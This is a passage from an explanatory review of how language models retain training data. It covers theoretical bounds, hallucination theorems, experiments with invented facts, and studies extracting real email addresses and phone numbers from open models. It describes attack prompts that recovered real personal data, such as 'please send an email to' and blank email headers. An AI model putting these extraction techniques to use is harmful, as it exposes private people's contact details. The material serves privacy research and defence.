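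They measure retention by how much the model reveals about its training data to someone who already knows the exact process that generated the data. That person is a perfect reference model. In this task, the person knows every contract's correct text, so the correct text counts as structure, and what remains is mostly typing errors. For a learner with the lowest possible error, the bound is

bits retained ≥ S × (d + 1)/2 × h(q) − n log₂ n

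where S is the expected number of singletons, (d + 1)/2 is their average length, and q is the chance that a bit is wrong. The function h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the average number of bits needed to record whether a given bit is wrong. With 1,000 companies, contracts of 999 bits and an error in one bit out of ten, S is 368 and h(q) is 0.469. The model must then retain at least 76,000 bits about its particular training examples, most of which describe typing errors.

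The bound weakens quickly as accuracy falls. In this example, it reaches zero for a learner whose error is about one percentage point above the minimum. A slightly less accurate learner might therefore avoid retaining particular examples, although the theorem doesn't show that it would.

More data also helps, because few or no singletons remain once the number of examples is well above the number of companies. A learner with many copies of the same contract can take the most common value of each bit and discard the errors. It has to keep irrelevant content when it has too few examples to separate that content from the structure.

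Brown and colleagues separately tested whether the retained bits could be extracted in practice, which the theorem doesn't show. They trained simple classifiers, including neural networks, to sort strings of bits into groups. They then attacked them using only the classifiers' outputs, for example by searching for the input that a classifier would most confidently assign to each group. On average, they recovered over 97% of the bits in the singletons.

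### How far the theorems apply to secrets

In both theorems, retention improves accuracy because examples of the same type come up again. The label of a rare bird helps a model label the next bird of its kind, and a flawed copy of a contract helps it predict the next copy. A random password helps predict only itself, so retaining it is useful only if the same record comes up again.

Retaining Anna's phone number saves 13.3 bits each time it appears in new text. If a tenth of new documents each repeated a number that had appeared once in training, forgetting all those numbers would add an average of 1.3 bits per document. The increase would be close to zero if private numbers almost never reappeared.

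Feldman proved a similar result for classifiers. If every type is either common enough to appear many times in training or rarer than 1 in 2n², a learner that fits none of the singletons adds at most 1/n to its error. When n is 1,000, that is at most one extra mistake in 1,000 cases. The long-tail argument depends on types of intermediate frequency, which appear about once in training and are likely to appear again.

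To take advantage of this, a learner must recognise which singletons are secrets, and it can often do so from their structure. A long random string after the word "password" is unlikely to help with other text, and a model can learn this without retaining any particular password. Phone numbers are harder because a restaurant's number, which may appear on many future web pages, looks like a patient's, which may appear on none. Unless the surrounding text distinguishes them, a learner that has seen each number once is in the position Feldman describes.

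Several of the theorems' other assumptions carry over to language models only in part:

- **Rare types.** Text has a long tail, as Feldman's argument requires. But much of the training data for a large model repeats common facts, so the theorems apply mainly to the rare remainder.
- **Unrelated types.** Brown and colleagues assume that one source reveals nothing about another. Language models can often use one document to predict another, as with the email rule at Anna's company. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of their result to hold without this assumption.
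- **Near-optimal accuracy.** The theorems constrain only learners that are close to the lowest possible error, and a real model may be well above it.
- **The choice of task.** The theorems count every prediction equally. A hospital wants a model that writes good clinical notes, and it loses nothing of value if the model is bad at predicting patients' phone numbers.

The argument that retention is unavoidable is therefore strongest for rare facts that people will ask about again, such as the symptoms of an uncommon disease, and weakest for passwords, keys and identity numbers. A model may still retain a password, because doing so lowers the training error even if the password never appears again.

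### False statements from a model that knows only the structure

A model that learns structure without content can produce convincing falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave valid dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), but all were wrong, because the birthday is in autumn.

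Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often calibrated language models hallucinate. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with that probability in the kind of text it was trained on. Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, pushes models towards calibration because if a model gave its more likely statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would lower its training error.

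The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. In outline, it is

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are singletons, meaning that they concern people whose birthday appears only once. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate that about 20% of new birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays were not in the training data. A calibrated model must give such statements about 20% of its probability. But the training data don't contain the right dates for these people, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

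Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For birthdays, their bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of singletons, N is the number of training examples and δ is the miscalibration. With a 20% share, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, at least 18% of the answers are false. They also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so the bound is nearly exact in this case.

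The model makes these errors about people whose birthdays aren't in its training data, so it would make them even if it retained every birthday in that data. If it instead forgot the 20 million birthdays that appear only once and guessed when asked for them, it would make more errors.

The theorem gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times or follow a rule. Kalai and Vempala give arithmetic as an example, and the email rule at Anna's company is another.

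The bound predicts the general pattern better than it predicts a real model's exact error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration (2025)* found that the exact size of the relationship between singletons, calibration and false statements varied considerably with the model and the data. The framework also defines facts narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a statement counts as a fact only if the source of the training documents could produce it, so a true statement that the source could not produce counts as false.

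### Abstention

A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and Vempala caution that their theorem does not prove that false statements are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that makes no false statements. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise answers "I don't know". This system is consistent with the theorem because it isn't calibrated. It answers "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text.

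Developers can move a language model in this direction with post-training, the training after pretraining that shapes its behaviour. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave only partial credit. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is still more than "I don't know" earns.

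"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A random guess at a birthday loses almost nine points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

A model that can abstain can learn what birthdays look like without retaining Anna's birthday or inventing one for her. Invention is better for some purposes, such as when a hospital wants fictional notes for teaching and needs made-up names and phone numbers. Abstaining also doesn't show that the model hasn't retained a fact, since post-training can teach it to withhold an answer still stored in its weights.

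## Experiments with invented facts and random strings

The theorems set limits on learners that predict about as well as possible, but they don't describe what a language model retains at each stage of ordinary training. Retention is hard to measure on real text because nobody knows exactly how much of a clinical note follows from other notes. Some researchers therefore invent the training data. They draw every fact at random from a distribution they have chosen, so they can calculate how well a model that had learned only the structure would predict the facts. They count any improvement over that level as retention.

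### Three phases in learning about invented people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on biographies of invented people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. A program draws the attributes at random, picks a sentence pattern for each one, fills it in and shuffles the sentences. No attribute can be worked out from the others, so a model can reliably predict a person's employer only if it has seen that fact in training.

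The researchers compare the model's error with what they call the "no knowledge" baseline. This is the average number of bits needed by a model that knows how common each value is but knows nothing about any individual:

baseline = − Σ P(v) log₂ P(v)

P(v) is the share of people who have the value v. Suppose there are four employers, with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Encoding them takes 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, an average of 1.75. A model that hasn't learned that the employers differ in size needs 2 bits. A model that averages less than 1.75 bits must have stored information about individuals. The baseline is a reference model that contains all of the structure and none of the content. Such a model is hard to build for real data.

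The error passes through three phases during training. In the first, very short phase, it falls to the baseline as the model learns how common each value is. It then stays at the baseline, while the model's accuracy on individuals remains close to zero. Finally, it falls again as the model learns which values belong to which people. The pattern held when the researchers changed the learning rate, batch size or model size.

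The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues take this as support for a statistical explanation, in which the model must see several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the values belong to that person. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often, so the model takes twice as long to see enough biographies of each.

During the plateau, the model has learned what employers look like and how common each one is, but it can't match them to people. A language model can therefore hold structure alone for a while. Ordinary training continues past this point because the error can still fall, though in this task only if the model retains facts about individuals.

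The plateau also depends on how the researchers test for knowledge. They use sentence patterns that the model has not seen for that person, so a good score can't come from reciting a training sentence. This is a sensible test of factual knowledge, but it can miss content that a model has tied to one wording. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, show how large the gap can be. They trained Pythia-160M on similar biographies and checked whether it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly:

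| Biographies per person | Accuracy with the training wording | Accuracy with new wording |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95.8% | 15.4% |
| Five | 95.4% | 94.7% |

With one biography per person, the model had retained most of these first tokens, but a test with new wording would have missed nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model attends most to the tokens that best narrow down the answer. When a sentence pattern appears with many different answers, it does little to narrow them down, so the model relies on the name instead. Zucchet and colleagues never repeated a biography, so recall of exact sentences is less of a concern in their experiment. A hospital may have only one note about a given visit, so it should test with both the original wording and new wording.

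### The circuit that forms during the plateau

Although the error barely moves during the plateau, the model is changing internally. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Zucchet and colleagues summarize earlier research on how a trained model recalls a fact. An early attention layer combines the tokens of a person's name. Later layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table, supply what the model has stored about that name. A final attention layer then selects the item needed to complete the sentence, such as the birthplace.

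Early in training, this last connection is missing. When the model predicts a birthplace, it attends mostly to words such as "is a native of", which indicate that a place comes next, and much less to the name. Corrections after a wrong prediction therefore don't reach the name effectively, and the model learns little about the person. Attention to the name rises throughout the plateau.

To test whether this circuit controls the length of the plateau, the researchers trained one model and saved its attention patterns at several stages. They then trained new models using the saved patterns in place of the models' own. A new model given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model because they focused on the type of attribute rather than the name.

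Once the circuit has been trained on some people's biographies, it seems to work for facts about many others. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, but too much imbalance slowed learning again, probably because the model overfitted to the most frequent people. The model also ended up with more knowledge when it was trained on a small group first and then on everyone. Real text also mentions some people more often than others, so a model may learn from the many documents about public figures how to recall facts, and then retain facts about private people more quickly.

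### Confident errors about people outside the data

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people who were not in the training data. As soon as the models began to learn individuals, they also began to give confident, wrong answers about people they had not seen. They were less confident than they were about people in the training data, but still too confident, because a model with no information about a person should give each value a probability that matches how common it is.

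Suppose four employers each have a quarter of the workforce. A structure-only model, which has retained no individuals, needs 2 bits to encode a new person's employer. A model that assigns 85% probability to one arbitrary employer and 5% to each of the others needs 3.3 bits on average, so it predicts worse.

This error differs from the one in Kalai and Vempala's theorem because this model isn't calibrated and gives far too much probability to one value. The result also means that if a model confidently gives an employer for Anna in a test, it may be applying what it learned about other people to a name it has never seen.

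### Guessing and then memorizing random strings

In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) had already found similar stages of learning with random letters. They trained language models up to 100 times on the same string of 1,024 letters. The string's structure is its alphabet and letter frequencies, and its content is the order of the letters. The researchers chose random strings partly because private keys and phone numbers often resemble them.

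In what the researchers call the guessing phase, the models learned to spread probability evenly among only the letters in the string's alphabet. Accuracy levelled off at chance, which is 50% for a two-letter alphabet and about 4% for 26 letters. After about eight passes, Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B entered the memorization phase, in which they learned the letter at each position and their accuracy rose again.

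Strings with more varied letters took fewer passes to memorize, although they contain more information. A string from a 26-letter alphabet holds about 4,800 bits, while a two-letter string holds 1,024. Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B memorized the 26-letter strings first and had not finished the two-letter strings after 100 passes. Strings also took more passes when the researchers kept all 26 letters but made "a" more common, so the randomness of the string mattered more than the size of its alphabet. This suggests that a more random password is harder to guess but no harder for a model to retain.

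Llama 2 was an exception because it had no guessing phase for Latin letters. It could infer the alphabet from about 100 letters of the string, so it began at chance level before any training on the string. It did have a guessing phase with other alphabets. A missing plateau may therefore mean that a model learned the structure in earlier training or inferred it from the prompt.

The models also memorized positions in no particular order, so an extraction test that requires many correct tokens in a row could detect nothing even when a model has already memorized half of the string. Speicher and colleagues show how retention develops under extreme repetition, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

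### Learning a grammar while memorizing its strings

A random string has very little structure to learn, so a model can finish learning it before memorization begins. Ghosh and colleagues studied a harder case with formal languages, which are sets of strings generated by precise rules. One rule in their grammar produces "31" with 95% probability and "123" with 5%. A model can learn such rules from many strings, but the particular choices made in one string are content. A model that has learned this rule needs 0.07 bits to encode the common choice and 4.3 bits to encode the rare one.

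By the time the model predicted new strings best, it had already memorized nearly all the strings in a highly random language and a sizeable share in a more regular one, even by the study's measure, which is stricter than counterfactual memorization. The model memorizes different strings at different times, and it memorizes some before it has learned the language as well as it will. Stopping earlier would have reduced memorization, but the model would have learned the rules less well.

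Measuring memorization with a fixed error threshold gave misleading results in the same experiments. It showed no memorization in the highly random language, where even well-learned strings have a high error, and almost complete memorization in the regular language, where good predictions may come from the rules alone.

Training on more strings improved learning and reduced memorization by the stricter measure. A method called memorization-aware training also helped. After each pass, it calculates the share of test strings on which the model got worse, then leaves out the same share of training strings, choosing those the model predicts best. A string returns if the model starts to forget it. Across several languages, this reduced but did not eliminate memorization at the best point of training, while the average error on new strings stayed about the same or fell.

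A model may learn the different kinds of structure in ordinary text at different times. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trained small models on a mixture of natural text and invented examples of an entity-comparison task. The models first relied on how frequent the entities were, then on their position in the prompt, and finally, with enough examples of the task, on the correct method. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts during pretraining and found that models kept learning and forgetting them throughout, with the largest share learned in the final stretch. A general-purpose model is therefore unlikely to reach a point where it has learned all the structure it needs and retained no content. It may already have retained a much-repeated phone number while it is still learning the structure of clinical notes.

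### How many bits a model can hold

Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can retain. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token takes 11 bits to encode and a string takes 704. Since the strings share no useful patterns, almost every bit the trained model saves when encoding them is unintended memorization. The researchers kept adding strings until the total number of bits saved stopped rising.

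Each model memorized small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter (a single number in the model's weights). One model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, equivalent to some 35,600 strings. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used few of the extra bits for storage. These figures are a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

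Morris and colleagues then used passages of web text, which share patterns, unlike random strings. As they added passages, unintended memorization rose at first, then fell once the data exceeded the model's capacity. One theory is that a model that can't store every passage has to use patterns that apply to many of them. With the largest deduplicated datasets, the model correctly completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so its correct completions could be explained by predicting from general patterns.

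However, part of the measured fall may come from the reference, which for web text is a larger model. It predicts most passages better than the smaller model does, so those passages score zero even if the smaller model retained a few bits about them. The fall is good evidence that a model retains less about an average passage when the dataset is larger, but it doesn't establish that the model retains nothing about any particular passage.

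The figure of 3.6 bits doesn't hold in every experiment. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method and found about 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters and had to store a single random label for each four-token input. They also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Any of these differences could lower the result, and Song and Ye present it as a measurement of their own setup rather than an upper limit.

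The experiments mainly concern grokking, in which a model fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones. The examples were division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Small models often learned the general rule without first memorizing the answers, even when they had enough capacity to store them. Larger models memorized faster, so they tended to memorize first. Spare capacity alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model retains its examples.

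How quickly a model memorizes depends on how full it would become. On random labels, Song and Ye fit the number of passes through the data as

passes ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f)

where f is the size of the data as a fraction of the model's capacity. Data that would fill a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes to memorize, while data that would fill half of it takes about 3,100.

### The average document and the repeated secret

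Capacity can make retention look almost impossible in a large model. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. If it can hold 3.6 bits per parameter, its total capacity is 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes:

8 billion × 3.6 ÷ 15 trillion = 0.0019 bits per token

A document of 1,000 tokens would then get 1.9 bits on average, or 0.4 bits using Song and Ye's figure. Anna's phone number alone takes 13.3 bits. Both estimates also assume that a figure from much smaller models holds at this size.

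But a model doesn't divide its capacity equally among documents. The same 28.8 billion bits could store about 2 billion four-digit endings, not counting the bits needed to link them to names. Training favours content that often reduces the error, so a password in 256 documents has 256 chances to change the weights. Retaining a 128-bit key in full would raise the average over 15 billion documents by less than a hundred-millionth of a bit, which is too little for any measurement of the average to detect.

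The average capacity per record is more useful for predicting what happens to a typical record. Morris and colleagues trained models with 1.56 billion parameters on different amounts of text, then tried to tell which passages were in the training data. With 18.9 million passages, or about 297 bits of capacity for each, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96. With 171 million passages, or about 33 bits for each, it fell to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The passages contained no duplicates, so these results may not apply to repeated text, such as a password that appears on hundreds of pages.

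### Sensitive text planted in pretraining

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested repeated records in larger models and more realistic training data. They trained pairs of models on the same web text, but added invented biographies, book passages, chats and test questions to the data for one model in each pair. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The added text made up at most 0.08% of the training tokens, and they removed web documents that overlapped with it.

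The models have 1.2 or 8.3 billion parameters, according to *Hubble* (2025), and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, their average capacity would be:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Average capacity per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 100 billion | 43 bits |
| 1.2 billion | 500 billion | 9 bits |
| 8.3 billion | 100 billion | 299 bits |
| 8.3 billion | 500 billion | 60 bits |

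Repetition mattered far more than these averages suggest. When prompted with the preceding part of a biography, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens gave the next personal detail correctly almost every time if the biography had appeared just 16 times. For the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues also tested whether its error on a book passage revealed that the passage was in the training data:

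| Copies in the training data | AUC (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.00 |

This test usually could not identify a passage that appeared only once, but a single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks for models trained on 100 billion tokens. The larger model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned a noticeably higher probability to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times, but it began to reproduce passages exactly only at 16 copies.

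The models learned structure from the same biographies. Models trained with the added text gave higher probabilities to unseen invented biographies than matching models trained without it. They had learned how such biographies read and which details tend to go together, but they had also retained the details of people who appeared often.

Some details were easier to recover than others. Each biography ended with a random 32-character identifier, which can hold up to 128 bits. The models could reproduce it when given the rest of the biography, but when given only the name, they continued with a generic sentence. Email addresses were easy to recover from every prompt, but in the researchers' example, Dora Sloan's address is dora@gmail.com, so a model could guess much of it from her name and Gmail's popularity.

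With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly all the tests than those trained on 100 billion. Larger models memorized more and needed fewer copies to do so. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus, but their experiment kept the number of copies fixed. A developer who collects five times as much web text may also collect more copies of the same password and many new passwords.

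Timing also made a large difference. In models with about a billion parameters, the researchers added the sensitive text only during certain parts of training. When they added it in the first quarter, their tests found no memorization in the final model. Copies saved during training showed that the model had retained some of the text and then forgotten it when the text stopped appearing. When they added it in the last quarter, the final model retained more of it than when they spread the same text throughout training.

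Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies similarly suggest that a final model doesn't retain facts from data it saw before the end of the plateau. A hospital could therefore train a model on its notes early and on public text afterwards. It would have to protect any copies of the model saved in between, and check that the final model had not forgotten the structure of the notes along with the patients' details. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on memorization, so a more effective prompt might still recover something from the final model.

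## Personal information in open models with known training data

Researchers control how often planted text appears in training data, but the frequency of real contact details depends on how often people copy them into email signatures, web pages and software files. To study what models retain of these details, researchers compare the output of open models with their published training data. Large models reproduce some real addresses and phone numbers. Reported rates differ by more than a factor of ten, and researchers disagree about whether this reproduction shows retention.

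### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured extraction from the GPT-Neo models in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). These models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. The researchers used the standard extraction test on passages from the Pile, with a suffix of 50 tokens. A model ten times larger completed about 19 percentage points more of the passages. Passages with more copies in the training data were also easier to extract, and the trend continued up to about 900 copies. Longer prompts also made extraction easier, with the 6-billion-parameter model completing 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

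The researchers deliberately filled this sample with repeated text, so the percentages are far higher than for ordinary text. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

They also checked whether larger models were simply better at guessing. GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed about 6% of the same passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Predictable text therefore explains only a small part of GPT-Neo's result.

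Later work supports the trend with model size. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) found that, in small test models, those with more layers memorized more, and that more training data reduced memorization. The interpretation of a successful completion has changed, however. An average over all text combines software licences with private addresses, so it can't show which of them a model retains. The effect of prompt length is also ambiguous for personal data, because a longer prompt may help either by identifying the passage more precisely or by containing more of the answer.

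### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the training passages that models reproduce into three kinds. The passages come from a public list of every training passage for which the Pythia models, given 32 tokens, produce the next 32 exactly.

| Kind | How the researchers identify it | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
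| Recitation | At least six copies in the training data | Software licences, scripture, standard web page code |
| Reconstruction | A repeating or counting pattern | Chapter indexes, numbered lists |
| Recollection | Neither of these | Legal and religious passages with small variations |

In reconstruction, a model uses learned structure to produce text that it appears to have retained. For example, Liu and colleagues removed sequences that count in Roman numerals from the training data, and their models could still continue them. The smallest Pythia models continued such patterns almost as well as the largest.

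Recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.5% of memorized passages in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Prashanth and colleagues consider it the kind of memorization most relevant to privacy, because it covers text that a model reproduces after only a few exposures. Rare passages were more likely to be memorized if the prompt was unusual and the continuation was predictable. The researchers suggest that an unusual prompt works as a unique index because it appears in the training data only before that one continuation. A rare surname before a phone number might have the same effect.

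Recitation, reconstruction and recollection don't correspond exactly to structure and content. Recitation includes both a licence shared by thousands of programs, which belongs to nobody in particular, and a phone number that Anna's signature repeats in hundreds of emails, which is still her own. The test for reconstruction covers only repetition and counting, so if Anna's email address follows her company's naming rule and appears once, it is classed as recollection, even though a model could work it out from the rule.

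Contact details seem to be over-represented among memorized text. In a master's thesis, *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting*, Leybzon (2024) tested OLMo 7B on the openings of 1.2 million training documents. The finished model completed 2.19% of them exactly. A second language model sorted the texts by type, with some errors. Contact details made up 1.59% of the memorized texts but only 0.48% of a random sample. This implies that the model completed about 7% of the openings that contained mainly contact details, about three times the overall rate. News made up 0.22% of the memorized texts and 7.15% of the sample.

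However, many of the contact details that the model reproduced for most of its training followed templates. Leybzon's earliest result also suggests that templates matter. After less than 1% of training, the model completed 3,096 of the openings. If the documents were spread evenly through training, it had seen only about 11,000 by then, and it is unlikely to have retained more than a quarter of those. Most of the 3,096 were therefore probably predictable or had near-copies elsewhere.

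This weakens one of the thesis's recommendations. Leybzon tentatively advises developers not to put sensitive data at the start of training, because texts memorized early tended to stay memorized. If those texts were mostly templates, their persistence is weak evidence about private records. In the *Hubble* experiments, which controlled when the sensitive text appeared, models forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

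### A direct test on 483 items

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested whether the Pythia models reproduce personal information from the Pile. They searched the Pile for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, checked a sample of the matches by hand, and kept 483 genuine items. They then gave the models up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the item exactly.

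Pythia-6.9B reproduced 13.6% of the items and Pythia-160M reproduced 2.7%. The rates they report for each type imply these counts:

| Type | Items tested | Reproduced by Pythia-160M | Reproduced by Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 5 | 42 |
| IP addresses | 127 | 6 | 18 |
| Phone numbers | 142 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 483 | 13 | 66 |

Nearly all of the increase with size comes from email and IP addresses. The phone number count ranged from two to six across the six models, with no steady trend.

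The models were also better at the predictable parts of an item. For the 61 phone numbers without a country code, Pythia-6.9B produced the right area code 12 times but the whole number only twice. Area codes are part of the data's structure, and the surrounding text often suggests a place, which makes the code easier to predict.

Subramani and colleagues call the reproduction of personal information "rampant" and recommend filtering it out of training data. But they didn't check how much of each answer the prompt already revealed, or test the models on similar items from outside the training data. Their result shows how often the models output the right string, but not how many of the 66 strings the models had retained.

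### Excluding prompts that give away the answer

Luo and colleagues designed their study to separate these two possibilities. They tested three multilingual models on mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages. For each email address or phone number in their sample, they prompted the model with the 100 tokens before it. They then measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt:

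overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and answer ÷ length of the answer

For phone numbers, they count only digits. For email addresses, they score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, ignoring endings such as ".com", and take an average of the two scores weighted by length.

Suppose a web page gives Anna's fax number as 555-0142, followed by her phone number, 555-0143. The two numbers share a run of six digits out of seven, so the overlap is 0.86. The model has to supply only the last digit, which carries at most 3.3 bits of information. An extraction test would still count the whole phone number as memorized.

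The largest model, mGPT3-13B, reproduced few items, and the prompt gave away most of nearly all of them:

| Type | Items reproduced | Share of prompts | Average overlap when reproduced | Average overlap otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |

When Luo and colleagues excluded prompts with an overlap of 0.5 or more, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. They call the cases that remain after this kind of exclusion cue-resistant memorization, and argue that only these are valid evidence that a model has memorized personal information. Half of the phone numbers came from French pages, which contain many near-identical numbers.

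A low success rate after the exclusion doesn't prove that the model retained nothing. If a model has retained Anna's phone number and the prompt also shows her fax number, the exclusion removes the case even though the model did retain the number. The measure also counts characters rather than bits, so it misses answers that are easy to guess for other reasons. For example, an address that begins with "info@" may be predictable even if it has little overlap with the prompt.

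A second test avoids some of these problems. Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 similar examples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At each level of overlap, the model reproduced these addresses about as often as the ones it had trained on. A model can't have retained an address it was never trained on, so this is strong evidence that the typical success in their data came from the prompt.

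In the few remaining cases, the 13-billion-parameter model reproduced one English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and one Swedish number with an overlap of 0.33. The model is very unlikely to have guessed that many missing digits, so it probably retained both numbers, unless they follow a pattern that the overlap measure misses.

### Real phone numbers without any cues

Luo and colleagues also asked the models for personal information without naming anyone. They used prompts such as "Please list some phone numbers", followed by a country code, and generated 20,000 outputs per language for each type of information. The largest model produced 2,074 real phone numbers and 140 real email addresses. None of these were among the items it had reproduced in the other tests.

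The researchers call this leakage negligible, partly because only 0.28% of the generated phone numbers were real and much of the output was generic. That percentage implies the model generated about 740,000 numbers. The 2,074 real ones are still many more than the 118 it reproduced when given the true preceding text.

To tell whether the model retained the 2,074 phone numbers, we need to know how many it would have produced by chance, which the study doesn't estimate. Suppose a country has 100 million possible phone numbers and 280,000 of them appear in the training data. Random guessing would produce one of those 0.28% of the time, the same rate as the model. A model that has learned which prefixes are common would do better than random guessing without retaining any number. The researchers could test whether chance explains the matches by checking the same output against real numbers from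 web pages outside the training data. Until someone does, the 2,074 numbers are weak evidence of retention, though too many to dismiss.

The harm may be small in either case. A phone number without a name reveals little about its owner, and anyone can find real numbers by dialling at random.

### Separating real addresses from invented ones

A model that has learned what email addresses look like can invent any number of them. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much these invented addresses inflate the apparent leakage. They listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that the models had seen in the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile, and counted an output as verified only if it was on the list.

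With prompts such as "please send an email to", GPT-Neo 1.3B produced an average of 1,632 different strings formatted as email addresses from 5,000 prompts, but only 27 were on the list. For phone numbers, it produced 939 strings, of which 15 were on the list. Counting by format alone would have overstated the verified leakage by a factor of about 60. Some of the other strings may still be real, since the researchers didn't check them against the rest of the Pile.

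Larger models produced more real email addresses, and a larger share of the addresses they produced were real. When the prompt was a blank email header, Pythia-160M produced 6 verified addresses per run, Pythia-1.4B produced 263, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, produced 374, or 7.5% of its addresses. Prompting GPT-J with the opening words of real training emails produced only slightly more, 413. An attacker who knows only what an email looks like can therefore recover about as many of these addresses as one who has some of the training data. The real openings helped more with phone numbers, recovering 180 from GPT-J compared with 76 for the blank header.

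Repetition had a large effect. Across all seven models and all the prompts, the researchers recovered these shares of the listed items:

| Appearances in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14 to about 50 | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| More than about 50 | 26.9% | 26.3% |

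Makhlouf and colleagues point out that a model may have built a verified address from a pattern such as first.last@enron.com instead of copying it. The table helps to separate these explanations. For phone numbers, the rate is flat at about 1.5% for up to five appearances. Unlike retention, lucky guessing should not increase with repetition, so much of this flat part may be guessing, especially if the company's numbers share a few prefixes. The rise to 26% is hard to explain this way, because a model that had learned only the prefixes should not favour the endings that appeared most often.

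These results seem to conflict with Prashanth and colleagues' finding that further copies made little difference once a passage had more than five, but the two studies count different things. Prashanth and colleagues count exact copies of a passage, prompt the model with its opening, and allow for how predictable the text is to the model, which depends partly on repetition. Makhlouf and colleagues count every appearance of an address, in any context, and mostly use prompts that don't point to a particular person. Their comparison is more relevant to someone whose number is in a widely copied signature.

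### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies of personal information differ even before any correction for cues. Luo and colleagues also ran their test on GPT-J with the Enron emails, which makes it possible to check some explanations:

| | Subramani and colleagues | Luo and colleagues, main test | Luo and colleagues, Enron test |
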